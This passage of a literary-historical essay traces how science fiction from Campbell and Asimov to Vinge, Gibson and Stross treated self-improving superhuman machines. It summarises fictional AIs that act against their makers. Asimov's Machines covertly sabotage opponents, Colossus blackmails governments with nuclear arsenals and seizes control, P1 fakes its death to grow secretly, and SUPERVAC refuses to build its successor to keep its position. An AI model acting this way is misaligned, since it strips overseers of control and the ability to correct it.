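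Campbell's version still differs from Good's. A human being has the crucial idea. The machines had been cleverer than people for some time, but they started the process only because of an invasion. The process also ends, so Campbell's title is literal. F-2 tells the story about 125,000 years later, as the last of an obsolete type, in a solar system with countless millions of force minds that nothing has replaced. Campbell too puts a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he sets it far above us.

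Five years later, Campbell became editor of *Astounding*, which published most of Asimov's early robot stories. Asimov gave him much of the credit for formulating the Three Laws. The best-known human-level robots in print therefore reached readers through an editor who had already imagined machines rapidly surpassing us, so they probably didn't stay at human level just because nobody involved had thought of going further.

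### Asimov's stationary machines

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines run the world economy in 2052. Small errors begin to appear, and Deseret News (2026) notes that they fall most heavily on people linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement that wants to take power back from the Machines. Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm as possible, because they have concluded that humanity would be worse off without the Machines.

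These Machines outthink everyone in the story, at least about economics and politics. Their design also involves a version of Good's feedback. Mathematicians spent years designing a brain that could help with design calculations, used it to design a more complicated brain, and continued through ten steps. The experts can no longer understand the resulting Machines in detail. But people directed each step, Asimov does not suggest that later steps went faster, and nobody in the story proposes an eleventh.

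In Asimov's "The Last Question", published in the November 1956 issue of Science Fiction Quarterly, a giant computer called Multivac adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it quickly or well enough. The story begins in 2061, when Multivac has just worked out how to run the Earth on solar power. Two of its attendants get drunk and ask it, for a five-dollar bet, whether anyone can ever reverse the running down of the universe. Multivac replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

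The same question and the same reply recur through a series of later machines:

1. The Microvac guides a family's spaceship. Computers had grown for a thousand years until one covered a hundred square miles, and then better components shrank them. This one fits aboard the ship and is far more complex than Multivac.
2. The Galactic AC serves a galaxy full of immortal people. It occupies a small world of its own and is about a thousand feet across.
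3. The Universal AC lies mostly in hyperspace, outside ordinary space, and the visible part is a globe two feet wide.
4. The Cosmic AC lies wholly in hyperspace, and its material is neither matter nor energy.
5. The last machine, called simply AC, outlives the stars and humanity. It finally works out the answer and, having nobody left to tell, demonstrates it by creating light.

Asimov describes the feedback explicitly when he reaches the Universal AC. People have long since stopped helping to make these machines. Each one designs and builds a better successor, which absorbs its data and individuality. Nine years later, Good asserted nearly the same step with the word "unquestionably".

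Asimov's machines improve far more slowly than Campbell's, though. Campbell's F-1 builds F-2 in what seems to be minutes, while each Universal AC takes a million years or more to gather the data for its successor. At that rate, the story's span of about ten trillion years leaves room for at most ten million machines. The bottleneck in Asimov's story is data, and a cleverer machine doesn't seem to collect it any faster.

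The slow pace gives humans time to become immortal, leave their bodies, and merge into a single mind, so they never face a machine that has suddenly surpassed them. The machines also remain obedient throughout, so Good's worry about docility does not arise.

### Machines that grow by addition

Many other writers imagined superhuman machines made more simply, by connecting a great deal of equipment. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers link all the computers on ninety-six billion planets into one and ask it whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and kills the man who leaps to switch it off. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups this story with Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), in which the world's telephone network acquires a mind. Brown's machine surpasses us all at once, and the story ends a few seconds later, so readers never learn whether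 it could improve itself.

Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, wakes in much the same way, but Heinlein gave a neuron count. The narrator says that a human brain has about ten billion neurons and that Mike woke up when he had more than one and a half times as many artificial ones. Good had also used the ten billion figure for the human cortex in 1962, when estimating the cost of an intelligent machine.

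If intelligence depended on the number of parts, Mike would be somewhat cleverer than a person. He can hold many conversations at once, calculate the odds of a revolution and impersonate a politician on television, all well beyond any person. But he also plays childish jokes and needs the narrator to tell him which ones are funny. He learns a great deal but never redesigns himself, and he stops speaking after a bombardment near the end of the story.

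### Colossus after the switch-on

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin leads the team that builds a computer to control America's nuclear missiles. Because the computer has no fear or anger, it is expected never to start a war by mistake. The builders seal Colossus inside a mountain to keep enemies from interfering with it, but this also prevents the builders from interfering.

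Soon after it starts running, Colossus announces that another machine like it exists, and the Soviet Union admits to having built one, called Guardian. Colossus asks for a link. The two machines begin with elementary mathematics, soon go beyond anything their makers know, and then talk in a language no human can read. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. From then on the machines act as one, and Colossus gives orders to the world. Towards the end, it tells people to clear the Isle of Wight for a new and greater computer.

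Muehlhauser describes the plot as an arms race in which one machine improves itself enough to take control of the planet. This summary is fair, but it combines several kinds of improvement. Colossus is more capable than its designers intended, it learns, and it joins forces with an equal. It can do all of this with the equipment people gave it. Colossus designs a better machine only in the plans for the Isle of Wight, and the novel ends before anyone builds it.

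The takeover also does not depend much on superintelligence. A machine of ordinary human ability could blackmail the world if it had sole control of two nuclear arsenals and nobody could reach its off switch.

Good had described a similar meeting four years earlier, in 1962. If the first two machines were American and Russian, he wrote, they might hold a summit by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one. He treated this as a possible route to world government, wanted the United Nations to control the result, and added the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" Jones portrayed nearly the same events as a nightmare, though there is no sign that he had read the essay.

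### Lem's lecturer

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published *Golem XIV* in 1973, according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. The story takes the form of lectures by a computer of the 2020s. The American military builds Golem as a strategist, but it loses interest in war and explains to scientists how badly evolution designed them.

Golem is far more intelligent than its listeners. In a lecture that Lem added in 1981, it describes higher levels of mind separated by dangerous gaps. A mind can cross a gap only by rebuilding itself, and it may not survive. So Lem's machines can improve themselves, but doing so becomes more dangerous as they advance, and there is no reason for their progress to speed up. The book did not appear in English until 1984.

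### How the eight works compare

| Work | Does the machine far surpass us? | Does it improve itself or its successors? | Does improvement speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* (1872) | Only in a forecast | No, people improve it | It is fast compared with evolution |
| "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and then it stops |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Yes, in running the world | Yes, under human direction | Asimov does not say |
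| "Answer" (1954) | Yes | No | No, there is one jump |
| "The Last Question" (1956) | Yes | Yes | No, each late generation takes a million years or more |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | In some abilities | He learns, but engineers add the parts | No |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Yes | It learns and merges, and plans a successor | Briefly, after the switch-on |
| *Golem XIV* (1973) | Yes | Yes | No |

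Machines that surpass us are common in this list, and machines that improve themselves are fairly common. Self-improvement that accelerates is rare, and only Campbell's story has a clear yes in every column. A later novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), comes close. In Muehlhauser's summary, a program spreads from computer to computer, discovers how to raise its own intelligence, and fakes its death to grow in secret.

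The list consists of exceptions, so it can't show how common any of this was. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computers in older stories, suggests that fear of domination by machines may not have been writers' main concern. One computer in the survey, Emmy, solves mathematical problems so complex that her operators are in awe of her. When she becomes self-aware, she acquires a very human worry. She starts doing simple sums and typing "Who am I?" over and over.

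The machines that far surpass humans are mostly buildings, networks or clouds of energy, while the robots that walk and talk with people stay near human level. Asimov wrote both kinds, sometimes in the same book. This pattern fits the explanation that drama needs characters on a human scale.

### What Good owed to science fiction

In the 1965 paper, just after describing the intelligence explosion and the last invention, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point "outside of science fiction". He added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He therefore believed that science fiction had already made the point.

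Good could not have meant *Colossus* or *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, because he wrote the paper before either existed. *Good 1964*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes his note that he finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. Of the writers discussed here, that leaves Butler, Campbell, Asimov and Brown, but he named none of them in the remark.

Good described only one plot, in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Ptak (2011) found a very similar story, Jackson Granholm's "Day of Reckoning", in the July 1956 issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. In the story, the operators of a computer called SUPERVAC ask it for the detailed design of its "superior successor". SUPERVAC behaves erratically for about twelve hours, then replies that it has an excellent position and does not wish to give it up. Good may well have seen the story, since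 he published an article in the same magazine in 1959. This is only a guess, because two people could easily have thought of the same joke.

Even if Good had read it, he may not have taken the main idea from fiction. In 1962, when he predicted an "explosive" development in science, he cited his 1959 report and a page from a 1951 statistics journal. If the 1951 page contained the idea, it came before "Answer", "Day of Reckoning" and "The Last Question". His remark shows that he had seen the point made in science fiction, but not whether he learned it there.

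Turing is a clearer case of a scientist who used a novel. In the 1951 lecture, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Butler's *Erewhon* describes. Scientists and science fiction writers had therefore passed the idea of an intelligence explosion back and forth for decades before Vinge, who belonged to both groups.

### What the stories left out

Most of the stories set their machines far in the future. Butler's treatise allows twenty million years, Campbell chose the year 2538, and Asimov's machines stop needing human designers only in the very remote future. *Colossus* feels much closer to the present, but Jones needed only a plausible secret project and had no reason to defend a date. Good guessed 1978, and Vinge later based his estimate on the growth of computing power. Both estimates gave readers reason to expect these events in their own lifetimes.

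The stories also gave little reason why one improvement should lead to another. The mathematician John von Neumann had offered part of one in 1949 lectures, which Muehlhauser quotes. He proposed that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex and capable than itself. This would explain why machines might improve slowly for centuries and then very fast, but von Neumann did not say how near the critical level was.

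Good argued that any machine better than its designers at designing machines would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, whoever had built it and for whatever purpose. Campbell's machines needed an alien invasion and a hint from Roal before they began designing better machines. If Good's argument is right, it applies even in stories about human-level robots, whereas a reader could take "The Last Question" to be about one remarkable line of computers and see no conflict with such a robot in the next story.

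## How did the argument reach science fiction writers?

Vinge is the writer most closely associated with the argument, but he did not get it from Good. In a 2007 interview with Reason magazine, *Superhuman Imagination*, he said that he found Good's 1965 paper only in "probably the 1990s", about thirty years after he began writing about the idea. He traced his version to the fiction he grew up on, including stories by Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and Campbell. Those writers had often left out the idea that superintelligence might arrive soon, which Vinge said was obvious by the time of his childhood to anyone with enough optimism.

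### A chimpanzee and a rejection letter

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. In his preface to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled that he wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. Scientists in the story would try the link on chimpanzees first. He described the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, and planned to write "the important story", with a human hero, once the first had made him famous.

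The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has a link to a computer that holds all the US government's information, both secret and public. The Library of Congress takes up barely a tenth of it. When he steals a small plane, its stalling speed and the runway length come to mind. He can't yet control the link, and when he needs a password, he gets so much of a report on codes that he screams. Norman can look up more than any person knows, but when he runs away from home he takes his favourite books and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts. Readers can follow him because a chimpanzee with this link is still roughly comparable to a human, while a person with the same link would not be.

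Campbell bought the story for *Analog*, the new name of *Astounding*, and it appeared in 1966. Vinge never wrote the sequel. *Vinge law*, an online article about writing clever characters, quotes his account from the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Vinge wrote that he once tried "something similar" to the sequel, and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Fans often retell this as the rejection of the sequel itself, as *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005) does. Campbell died in 1971, so he must have written the letter by then.

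Vinge learned from the experience that he could not say what a mind much greater than his own would do. He had extrapolated straightforwardly from technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, another online note, suggests that Campbell may only have meant that Vinge couldn't sell the story to him. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) finds the refusal odd, since Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories about superhumans.

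*Slan* is a weaker example than it seems, because van Vogt's superhumans read minds and are cleverer than ordinary people but worry and scheme much as the author might. In "The Last Evolution", Campbell had shown minds of pure force only from the outside, through a narrator who was their inferior. In his letter, he may have meant that no author can write such a mind from the inside, which would fit his own practice. Vinge quotes only the letter's opening, so this is a guess.

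Vinge advised keeping supermen offstage, or showing them in childhood or in disguise. He also suggested waiting until the superman is senile, an option Campbell had never mentioned.

### From a magazine column to the "opaque wall"

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He told *Locus* magazine in 2001 that he thought the future would become unknowable because people would no longer be the ones having the new ideas. *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes this interview and cites Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as the earliest known printed use of the word in this sense. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

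In the column, which was only about 900 words long, Vinge wrote that the coming singularity made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, so anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between. He also wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", but he did not name them.

Ten years later Vinge took the idea to the NASA symposium, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version of the talk that winter. He claimed that writers of hard science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". These writers try to keep their inventions consistent with known science, so they tend to start from present technology and work forward. They could once put superhuman minds millions of years in the future, but Vinge thought that even an empire covering only our solar system would now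 come after such minds.

A novelist in 1993 might plan a story about a colony near Saturn in 2150. Vinge expected superhuman minds by 2030 at the latest, so they would have been at work for at least 120 years when the story takes place. The novelist can still write the book, but a careful reader may ask why ordinary people are running the colony, or why there is a colony at all. This problem therefore affects only writers who want their futures to be realistic.

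In notes he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge said that science fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible, or for keeping them away from the plot. He thought one could classify space adventures by the trick the author used. He described two of them to Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview for *Strange Horizons* the same year. A writer can have an enormous disaster push technology back to a level the writer can describe, or can invent a law of nature that limits progress, as Vinge did in his space novels. He said readers can often spot where an author has added something to keep the background intelligible.

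Vinge made his broadest claim about writers in a 2012 lecture at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. He called science fiction writers the first "career group" to feel the effects of the Singularity, and said this was true even if it never arrives. In 1993 he had described writers running into the wall through their own extrapolations, but now he pointed to pressure from readers. Some readers think the Singularity very likely and object to a supposedly realistic story that leaves it out, so even a writer who rejects the argument can feel this pressure.

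There is some evidence that readers had come to expect the Singularity in science fiction. Sullivan describes how James Nicoll, a regular in an online discussion group, asked for optimistic hard science fiction set in space in the near future, with no catastrophe and no Singularity. He probably wouldn't have asked for stories without a Singularity unless he was used to finding one. The word "first" is harder to support. Vinge didn't compare writers with any other profession, and Good, Minsky and other scientists had considered the consequences of an intelligence explosion decades earlier. But those scientists could continue their work much as before, while a novelist writing about 2150 might not be able to.

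### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the readers of hard science fiction before Vinge's column did. In February 1979, *Analog* printed his article "Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future", in which he argued that AI was short of computing power. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and described how a surgeon might move a human mind into a computer piece by piece.

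Vinge used Moravec's figures, though he cannot have taken the idea of the singularity from *Mind Children*, which appeared five years after Vinge's *Omni* column. In the 1993 essay he reported that most participants at the 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the hardware of the brain. That range made a date within the reader's lifetime seem reasonable. Vinge took his example of a slow transition, lasting decades or more, from Moravec's later book *Robot*. In 2007, Vinge called Moravec "a more radical explorer than just about any science fiction writer".

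The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the accelerating-progress argument famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but these books came too late to introduce the idea to the first writers who used it. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod was writing about "the Singularity" by 1996. In 2001, Charles Stross published the first of the stories that became his novel *Accelerando*, which came out in 2005, a few months before *The Singularity Is Near*.

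Kurzweil seems to have had more influence outside science fiction. The dictionary quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article on computers that win at games, which introduces the Singularity as Kurzweil's term. He probably influenced later writers partly through their readers, many of whom would have heard of the idea from him.

### Did Vinge change what other writers wrote?

A reviewer at The Alexandrian, a review site, claims that at least half of the significant science fiction writers from the previous two decades owe Vinge an enormous debt, direct or indirect, but quotes no writer who says so. Vinge took much less credit. He told Blaschke that the idea "arises very naturally" and that people who thought about technical progress in the late 20th century ran into it "for the most part independently".

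Publication dates can rule out some claims of influence, when the supposed source appeared after the story, but they can't prove that a later author read an earlier one. A borrowed word is better evidence, though the author may have picked it up second-hand. The best evidence is an author's own statement about what he read and what he changed as a result, but memory can be unreliable, and authors can't know what they would have written if Vinge had not been a writer.

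The simplest case is Marc Stiegler, who evidently got the idea from Vinge, directly or not. In his story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989, one character asks another about Singularity and attributes it to Vinge, whose name the magazine misprinted as "Vernor and Vinge". The character defines it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, leaving out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential. Only six years after the *Omni* column, Stiegler was using Vinge's word for something closer to the accelerating-progress argument.

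MacLeod kept more of the original meaning. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker wants to contain any artificial intelligence "capable of improving itself" and looks forward to the day when people "control the Singularity". The capital letter and the self-improving machines make it very likely that Vinge was the ultimate source, but we can't tell from them whether MacLeod had read the 1993 essay, one of Vinge's novels, or a discussion by someone else.

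The American novelist David Brin gave more direct evidence in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, where he wrote that he considered a singularity very likely. He was then working on a sequel to Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and he said it would suggest that conservative robots had worked for thousands of years to prevent a human singularity, for fear that it would harm us. Brin used the concept to explain why people in Asimov's distant future are still so much like us. He also said that he was only making more explicit what Asimov had depicted all along. Vinge's idea seems to have changed how Brin understood Asimov's existing setting.

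Other writers probably reached the idea without Vinge. Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which engineered cells become intelligent and soon surpass their maker, appeared in *Analog* in June 1983. Magazines buy stories months ahead, so Bear had almost certainly finished his before Vinge's *Omni* column came out that January. Vinge later used the story as his example of a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours.

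Iain M. Banks wrote the first draft of *Use of Weapons*, a novel about a civilisation called the Culture, in 1974, nine years before Vinge's column. In the published Culture novels, vastly superhuman computers called Minds look after everyone. But Banks rewrote *Use of Weapons* before it came out in 1990, so the published version is not evidence of how intelligent the machines were in the first draft. In the acknowledgements he credits MacLeod, an old friend, with persuading him to return to the book.

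Stross has said that his *Accelerando* stories grew out of his job as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the internet boom of the late 1990s. The job might explain the feeling of a world changing too fast to follow, but it seems to explain less well why superhuman minds in the novel take planets apart to build computers. His account therefore does not rule out Vinge or Moravec as a source.

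The only evidence that the argument influenced the Australian writer Greg Egan is a similarity of theme. His novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about copies of human minds that live inside computers. That theme is closer to *Mind Children* than to Vinge's essay, but sharing it doesn't show that Egan took it from either. Egan, Stross and Brin had also influenced Vinge by 2007, when he named them among the writers who most inspired him.

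| Year | Articles and books of argument | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" |
| 1974 | | Banks drafts *Use of Weapons* |
| 1979 | Moravec's article in *Analog* | |
| 1983 | Vinge's column in *Omni* | Bear, "Blood Music" |
| 1988 | Moravec, *Mind Children* | |
| 1989 | | Stiegler, "The Gentle Seduction" |
| 1993 | Vinge's essay | |
| 1996 | | MacLeod, *The Stone Canal* |
| 1999 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | |
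| 2001 | | Stross, first *Accelerando* story |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Stross, *Accelerando* |

Sullivan also suggests that Banks, MacLeod and Stross resemble one another because they were a real social group with a shared materialist outlook, in which bodies and brains are machines that people can understand and then improve. This explanation is his guess as a reader, not something the writers told him. If he is right, one of them could have read Vinge and told the others about the idea, or they could have worked it out from the same premises without reading Vinge.

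There is therefore much better evidence that Vinge gave other writers a name for the problem than that he gave them the idea. The name let writers and readers argue and joke about "the Singularity". By 1994, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was describing enthusiasm for it as an illness whose victims thought industries such as microelectronics were too doomed to be worth working in. A decade later, readers of the technology site Slashdot were debating whether *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi*.

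### Computers, networks and cyberpunk

Vinge's ideas about superhuman intelligence spread in the same years as personal computers and the internet, which would have changed science fiction anyway. Vinge contributed to that change too. His novella *True Names* (1981) imagined a shared virtual world three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer* did, as Kevin Kelly points out in *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to 1995. Kelly adds that many veterans of the internet credited the novella with shaping their views on subjects such as privacy and anonymity. But a writer could borrow Vinge's virtual world without accepting any of his claims about superhuman intelligence, so the novella's influence is not evidence that those claims influenced science fiction.

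William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) became the best-known novel of cyberpunk, a style of science fiction about hackers, corporations and computer networks. In it, an agency called the Turing police destroys any AI that starts to make itself smarter, so Gibson plainly understood the danger of self-improving machines. He could have learned of it from Vinge's column in *Omni*, which had already published some of Gibson's stories. He could equally have found it in older science fiction or thought of it himself.

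The pace of real technology may also have discouraged writers from looking far ahead. Vinge told Salon in 1999 that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years. By then he found it very hard to keep up, partly because the people building the technology had learned to brainstorm like science fiction writers. Reason reported in 2007 that many of the genre's top writers were unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead. Some of them may have been thinking about superintelligence, but fear that their imagined gadgets would soon look dated would also explain their reluctance.

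A better sign that a writer had the intelligence explosion in mind is a story set far in the future that explains why machines have not overtaken people. A writer worried only that the gadgets would seem dated would not need to explain this. But such a story wouldn't show that the writer had learned the idea from Vinge. Frank Herbert published *Dune* in 1965, a year before Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!". He set it some twenty thousand years from now, in an empire with no thinking machines, and explained that people had destroyed them all in a holy war long before.

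## How do writers portray minds far beyond ours?

Herbert's holy war let him write about the far future without writing about machines much cleverer than himself. Such machines are hard to portray because an author cannot write out the reasoning of a much cleverer mind, and readers need characters whose wants and worries they can follow. Later writers found other ways around these difficulties.

### A mind cleverer than its author

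*Vinge law* quotes Yudkowsky's rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can get around this limit a little. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend an afternoon on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes at a glance, and he knew who had committed the crime before Holmes did.

These tricks work best for a mind that is only faster than ours. If a character thinks a million times faster than a person, its author could spend eleven and a half days working out what it thinks in one second. Extra time doesn't help an author portray strong superhumanity, Vinge's term for a mind that is qualitatively better than ours, just as it wouldn't help a dog write a Holmes story.

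This is especially awkward for novelists, because novels are best at showing other people's thoughts. In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) cites the literary scholar Dorrit Cohn, who argued that only narrative fiction can portray the unspoken thoughts of someone other than the speaker. Matthews adds that relatively few science fiction authors have attempted this for non-human minds. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who doubted that we could know what it is like to be a bat and thought our chances get worse the more a creature differs from us.

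Classics of Science Fiction calls it silly to conclude that nobody can describe a mind far beyond ours, since Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is fair for anything a writer describes from the outside, such as a rocket, which does not actually have to fly. But to set out a brilliant plan in full, the writer has to come up with one. Most writers therefore show what a superhuman mind achieves and leave out the thinking behind it.

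Writers also have to keep such a mind from taking over, so that the story can still be about what Vinge, talking to Blaschke, called "human-size characters".

### Ban the machines, or police them

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a commandment forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and most people have obeyed it for more than ten thousand years. Herbert gave the work of computers to people. Mentats train to calculate in their heads, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild take a drug called spice, which lets them foresee a safe course between the stars. Spice comes from a single desert planet, so the struggle for that planet, which is most of the plot, follows partly from the lack of computers.

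Herbert's characters give a reason for the ban that a reader of Good would not expect. Early in the novel, a Reverend Mother tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. In *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, the enemy is instead a machine called Omnius, which Mental Floss describes as a single consciousness that exists on many worlds and tries to enslave humanity. The change may reflect what readers had come to expect by 2002, though *Colossus* already had a machine tyrant in 1966.

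Herbert made the ban's long survival more believable by giving it the force of religion and letting a few planets, such as Ix, keep making advanced machines. The ban applies only to machines. An order of women has spent generations breeding people to produce a man with superhuman powers, and Paul turns out to be that man. Herbert writes from inside Paul's head, but mostly shows Paul's visions of possible futures, which are easier to write than superhuman reasoning.

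In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AIs are legal, but the Turing police watch for any that try to make themselves smarter. The recorded mind of a dead hacker tells the hero, Case, that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Case is working for an AI called Wintermute, which wants to join its other half, Neuromancer. Wintermute hires people, lies to them, and kills the three Turing agents who arrest Case. But the merger requires someone to speak a password that Wintermute cannot know, so it needs human help, which gives the human characters a role in the plot.

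The plot can last only until the police fail, and near the end Wintermute gets the merger it wanted. The combined mind appears on a screen in Case's hotel room, wearing the face of a man he knows. It says that it is now the whole of the matrix, the world's computer network, and that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. When Case asks what has changed, it says not much has. Gibson gives the new mind about a page. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that AIs in the network choose to appear as Voodoo gods in the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986). People therefore still meet something with a name and a personality.

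### Limit them by physics

Vinge's own best-known solution was to change the laws of nature. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Milky Way has four regions, or Zones, and physics permits better minds and faster ships the farther out one goes:

- **The Unthinking Depths**, around the galaxy's centre, allow hardly any intelligence.
- **The Slow Zone** contains Earth. Nothing there can travel faster than light, and machines cannot get far past the human level.
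- **The Beyond** has faster-than-light ships, real AIs, and many trading civilisations.
- **The Transcend** is the home of the Powers, superintelligences that people in the Beyond cannot understand.

The Zones make it less of a coincidence that a physical limit on intelligence lies near the human level. A limit that rises from close to zero at the centre of the galaxy to far above us at the edge must pass through the human level somewhere in between, and Vinge put Earth there.

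The story begins at the lower edge of the Transcend, where human researchers open an ancient archive and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. In the prologue, Vinge describes the Blight's growth from outside, as a countdown in which the new mind experiences more in each hour than in all the time before it. One ship escapes with more than a hundred children in cold sleep and lands on the Tines' planet, at the bottom of the Beyond.

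The Tines look like dogs. One alone is not much brighter than a dog, but a pack of four to eight exchanges thoughts by sound so quickly that it forms one person. When a member dies and another joins, the person changes. Because each pack is only about as clever as a human being, Vinge can use the Tines to show, from the inside, the kind of merging he imagined for strongly superhuman minds.

A librarian named Ravna Bergsndot sets out to rescue the children. As her ship descends, its automation gets stupider, and the crew has to take over jobs the ship used to do. The human characters therefore become more important as they approach the climax, which makes the author's job easier. Meanwhile, the Blight conquers civilisations far above them. Readers learn about it largely from messages on a galactic network, where strangers argue about what it wants and are often wrong.

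Vinge comes closest to showing a Power's thinking through Ravna's companion, Pham Nuwen. A Power called Old One has rebuilt him from the remains of dead spacefarers and sometimes speaks through him. When the Blight destroys it, Old One leaves fragments of its knowledge in Pham's head. Pham then acts on plans he can't explain, because the mind that made them was too large to fit in his, so readers see the results of superhuman reasoning without the steps.

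No human outwits the Blight. Pham uses a device that came with the children's ship to make the Slow Zone surge outward by thousands of light-years, which traps the Blight and a great many innocent civilisations.

Vinge described the Zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress", since he could set how clever the machines were by choosing where a scene took place. In the same interview he compared the singularity, which makes our near future unknown, with Fermi's paradox, the similar mystery of why we see no sign of alien intelligence in space. The Zones answer both questions, because superhuman minds exist only in regions where physics allows them, and we live outside those regions.

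There is no reason to think the real galaxy works like this. Vinge preferred to write hard science fiction, and he admitted to Blaschke that a realistic interstellar civilisation without superhuman minds takes "some almost fantastical assumptions".

In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), which takes place thousands of years earlier, everyone lives in the Slow Zone and nobody knows that the Zones exist. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review of the novel, notes that its human characters call the technologies they can't have "Failed Dreams" and come from societies that have lived with the failure for millennia. The villains make up for the lack of intelligent machines by infecting people's brains, which turns them into obsessive specialists called the Focused. An alien species that has only recently invented computers assumes that the Focused are AIs in revolt. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's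 *Vinge, Vernor* notes the irony that the spacefarers never discover the limits on them and choose the wrong direction for their next voyage.

### Skip the event, put it in the past, or stop before it

Vinge had tried a simpler method in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters arrive after everyone else has gone. They have a device that stops time inside a sphere, so a person can step in and come out millions of years later. About three hundred people who were inside these spheres during the 23rd century have come out to find the cities empty. They have travelled together for fifty million years, hoping to restart the human race. Then somebody leaves one of their leaders outside when the rest jump forward, and she grows old and dies alone. A detective from the 21st century investigates.

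The survivors disagree about what happened to humanity. One of them blames aliens. Vinge implies that people became something greater and left, but none of the survivors saw it happen. He shows how fast technology was advancing through the survivors' equipment. Someone who stayed in the 23rd century a few years longer than the rest can own machines that the others barely understand. The disappearance makes a good mystery, but the detective can solve only the murder and not what happened to humanity.

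In Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), the singularity took place long before the story starts. An AI called the Eschaton emerged from Earth's networks and instantly moved most of the population to planets around other stars. It told them in a message that it was not their god and forbade them to violate causality in its past. The order makes sense because faster-than-light ships can also travel in time, so an enemy could go back and prevent the Eschaton from existing.

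The Eschaton is useful to a novelist because its fear is so specific. It intervenes only when somebody threatens its history, so Stross can write about an old-fashioned empire with admirals, spies and revolutionaries. The empire sends a fleet to fight some visitors it does not understand, and plans to arrive before they do. Readers may still wonder why such a powerful mind cares about nothing else people do, and Stross can't easily explain its other interests, though he can leave them out of the story.

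Another option is to end the story before the Singularity. *Vinge law* quotes Vinge's line that the best writers can do is "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge". To hang ten is to ride a surfboard with all one's toes over the front. His novel *Rainbows End* (2006), set in San Diego in 2025, takes this approach. Robert Gu, a famous poet, has recovered from Alzheimer's disease and has to go back to school to learn about computers that people wear in their clothes and contact lenses. Because he is as lost as the reader, the other characters have a reason to explain things to him.

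In the same book, spies employ a hacker called Rabbit, who appears online as a cartoon rabbit and is suspiciously good at everything. They begin to wonder if Rabbit is an AI. Vinge never settles the question, and at the end he hints that Rabbit has survived the spies' attempt to get rid of it.

A story that ends before superintelligence arrives can portray its human characters realistically, because they still run the world. But the reader keeps waiting for the superintelligence, and the author risks making near-future predictions that prove wrong. Readers can now compare Vinge's *Rainbows End*, which is set in 2025, with what that year was actually like.

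### Watch it through the people who stay behind

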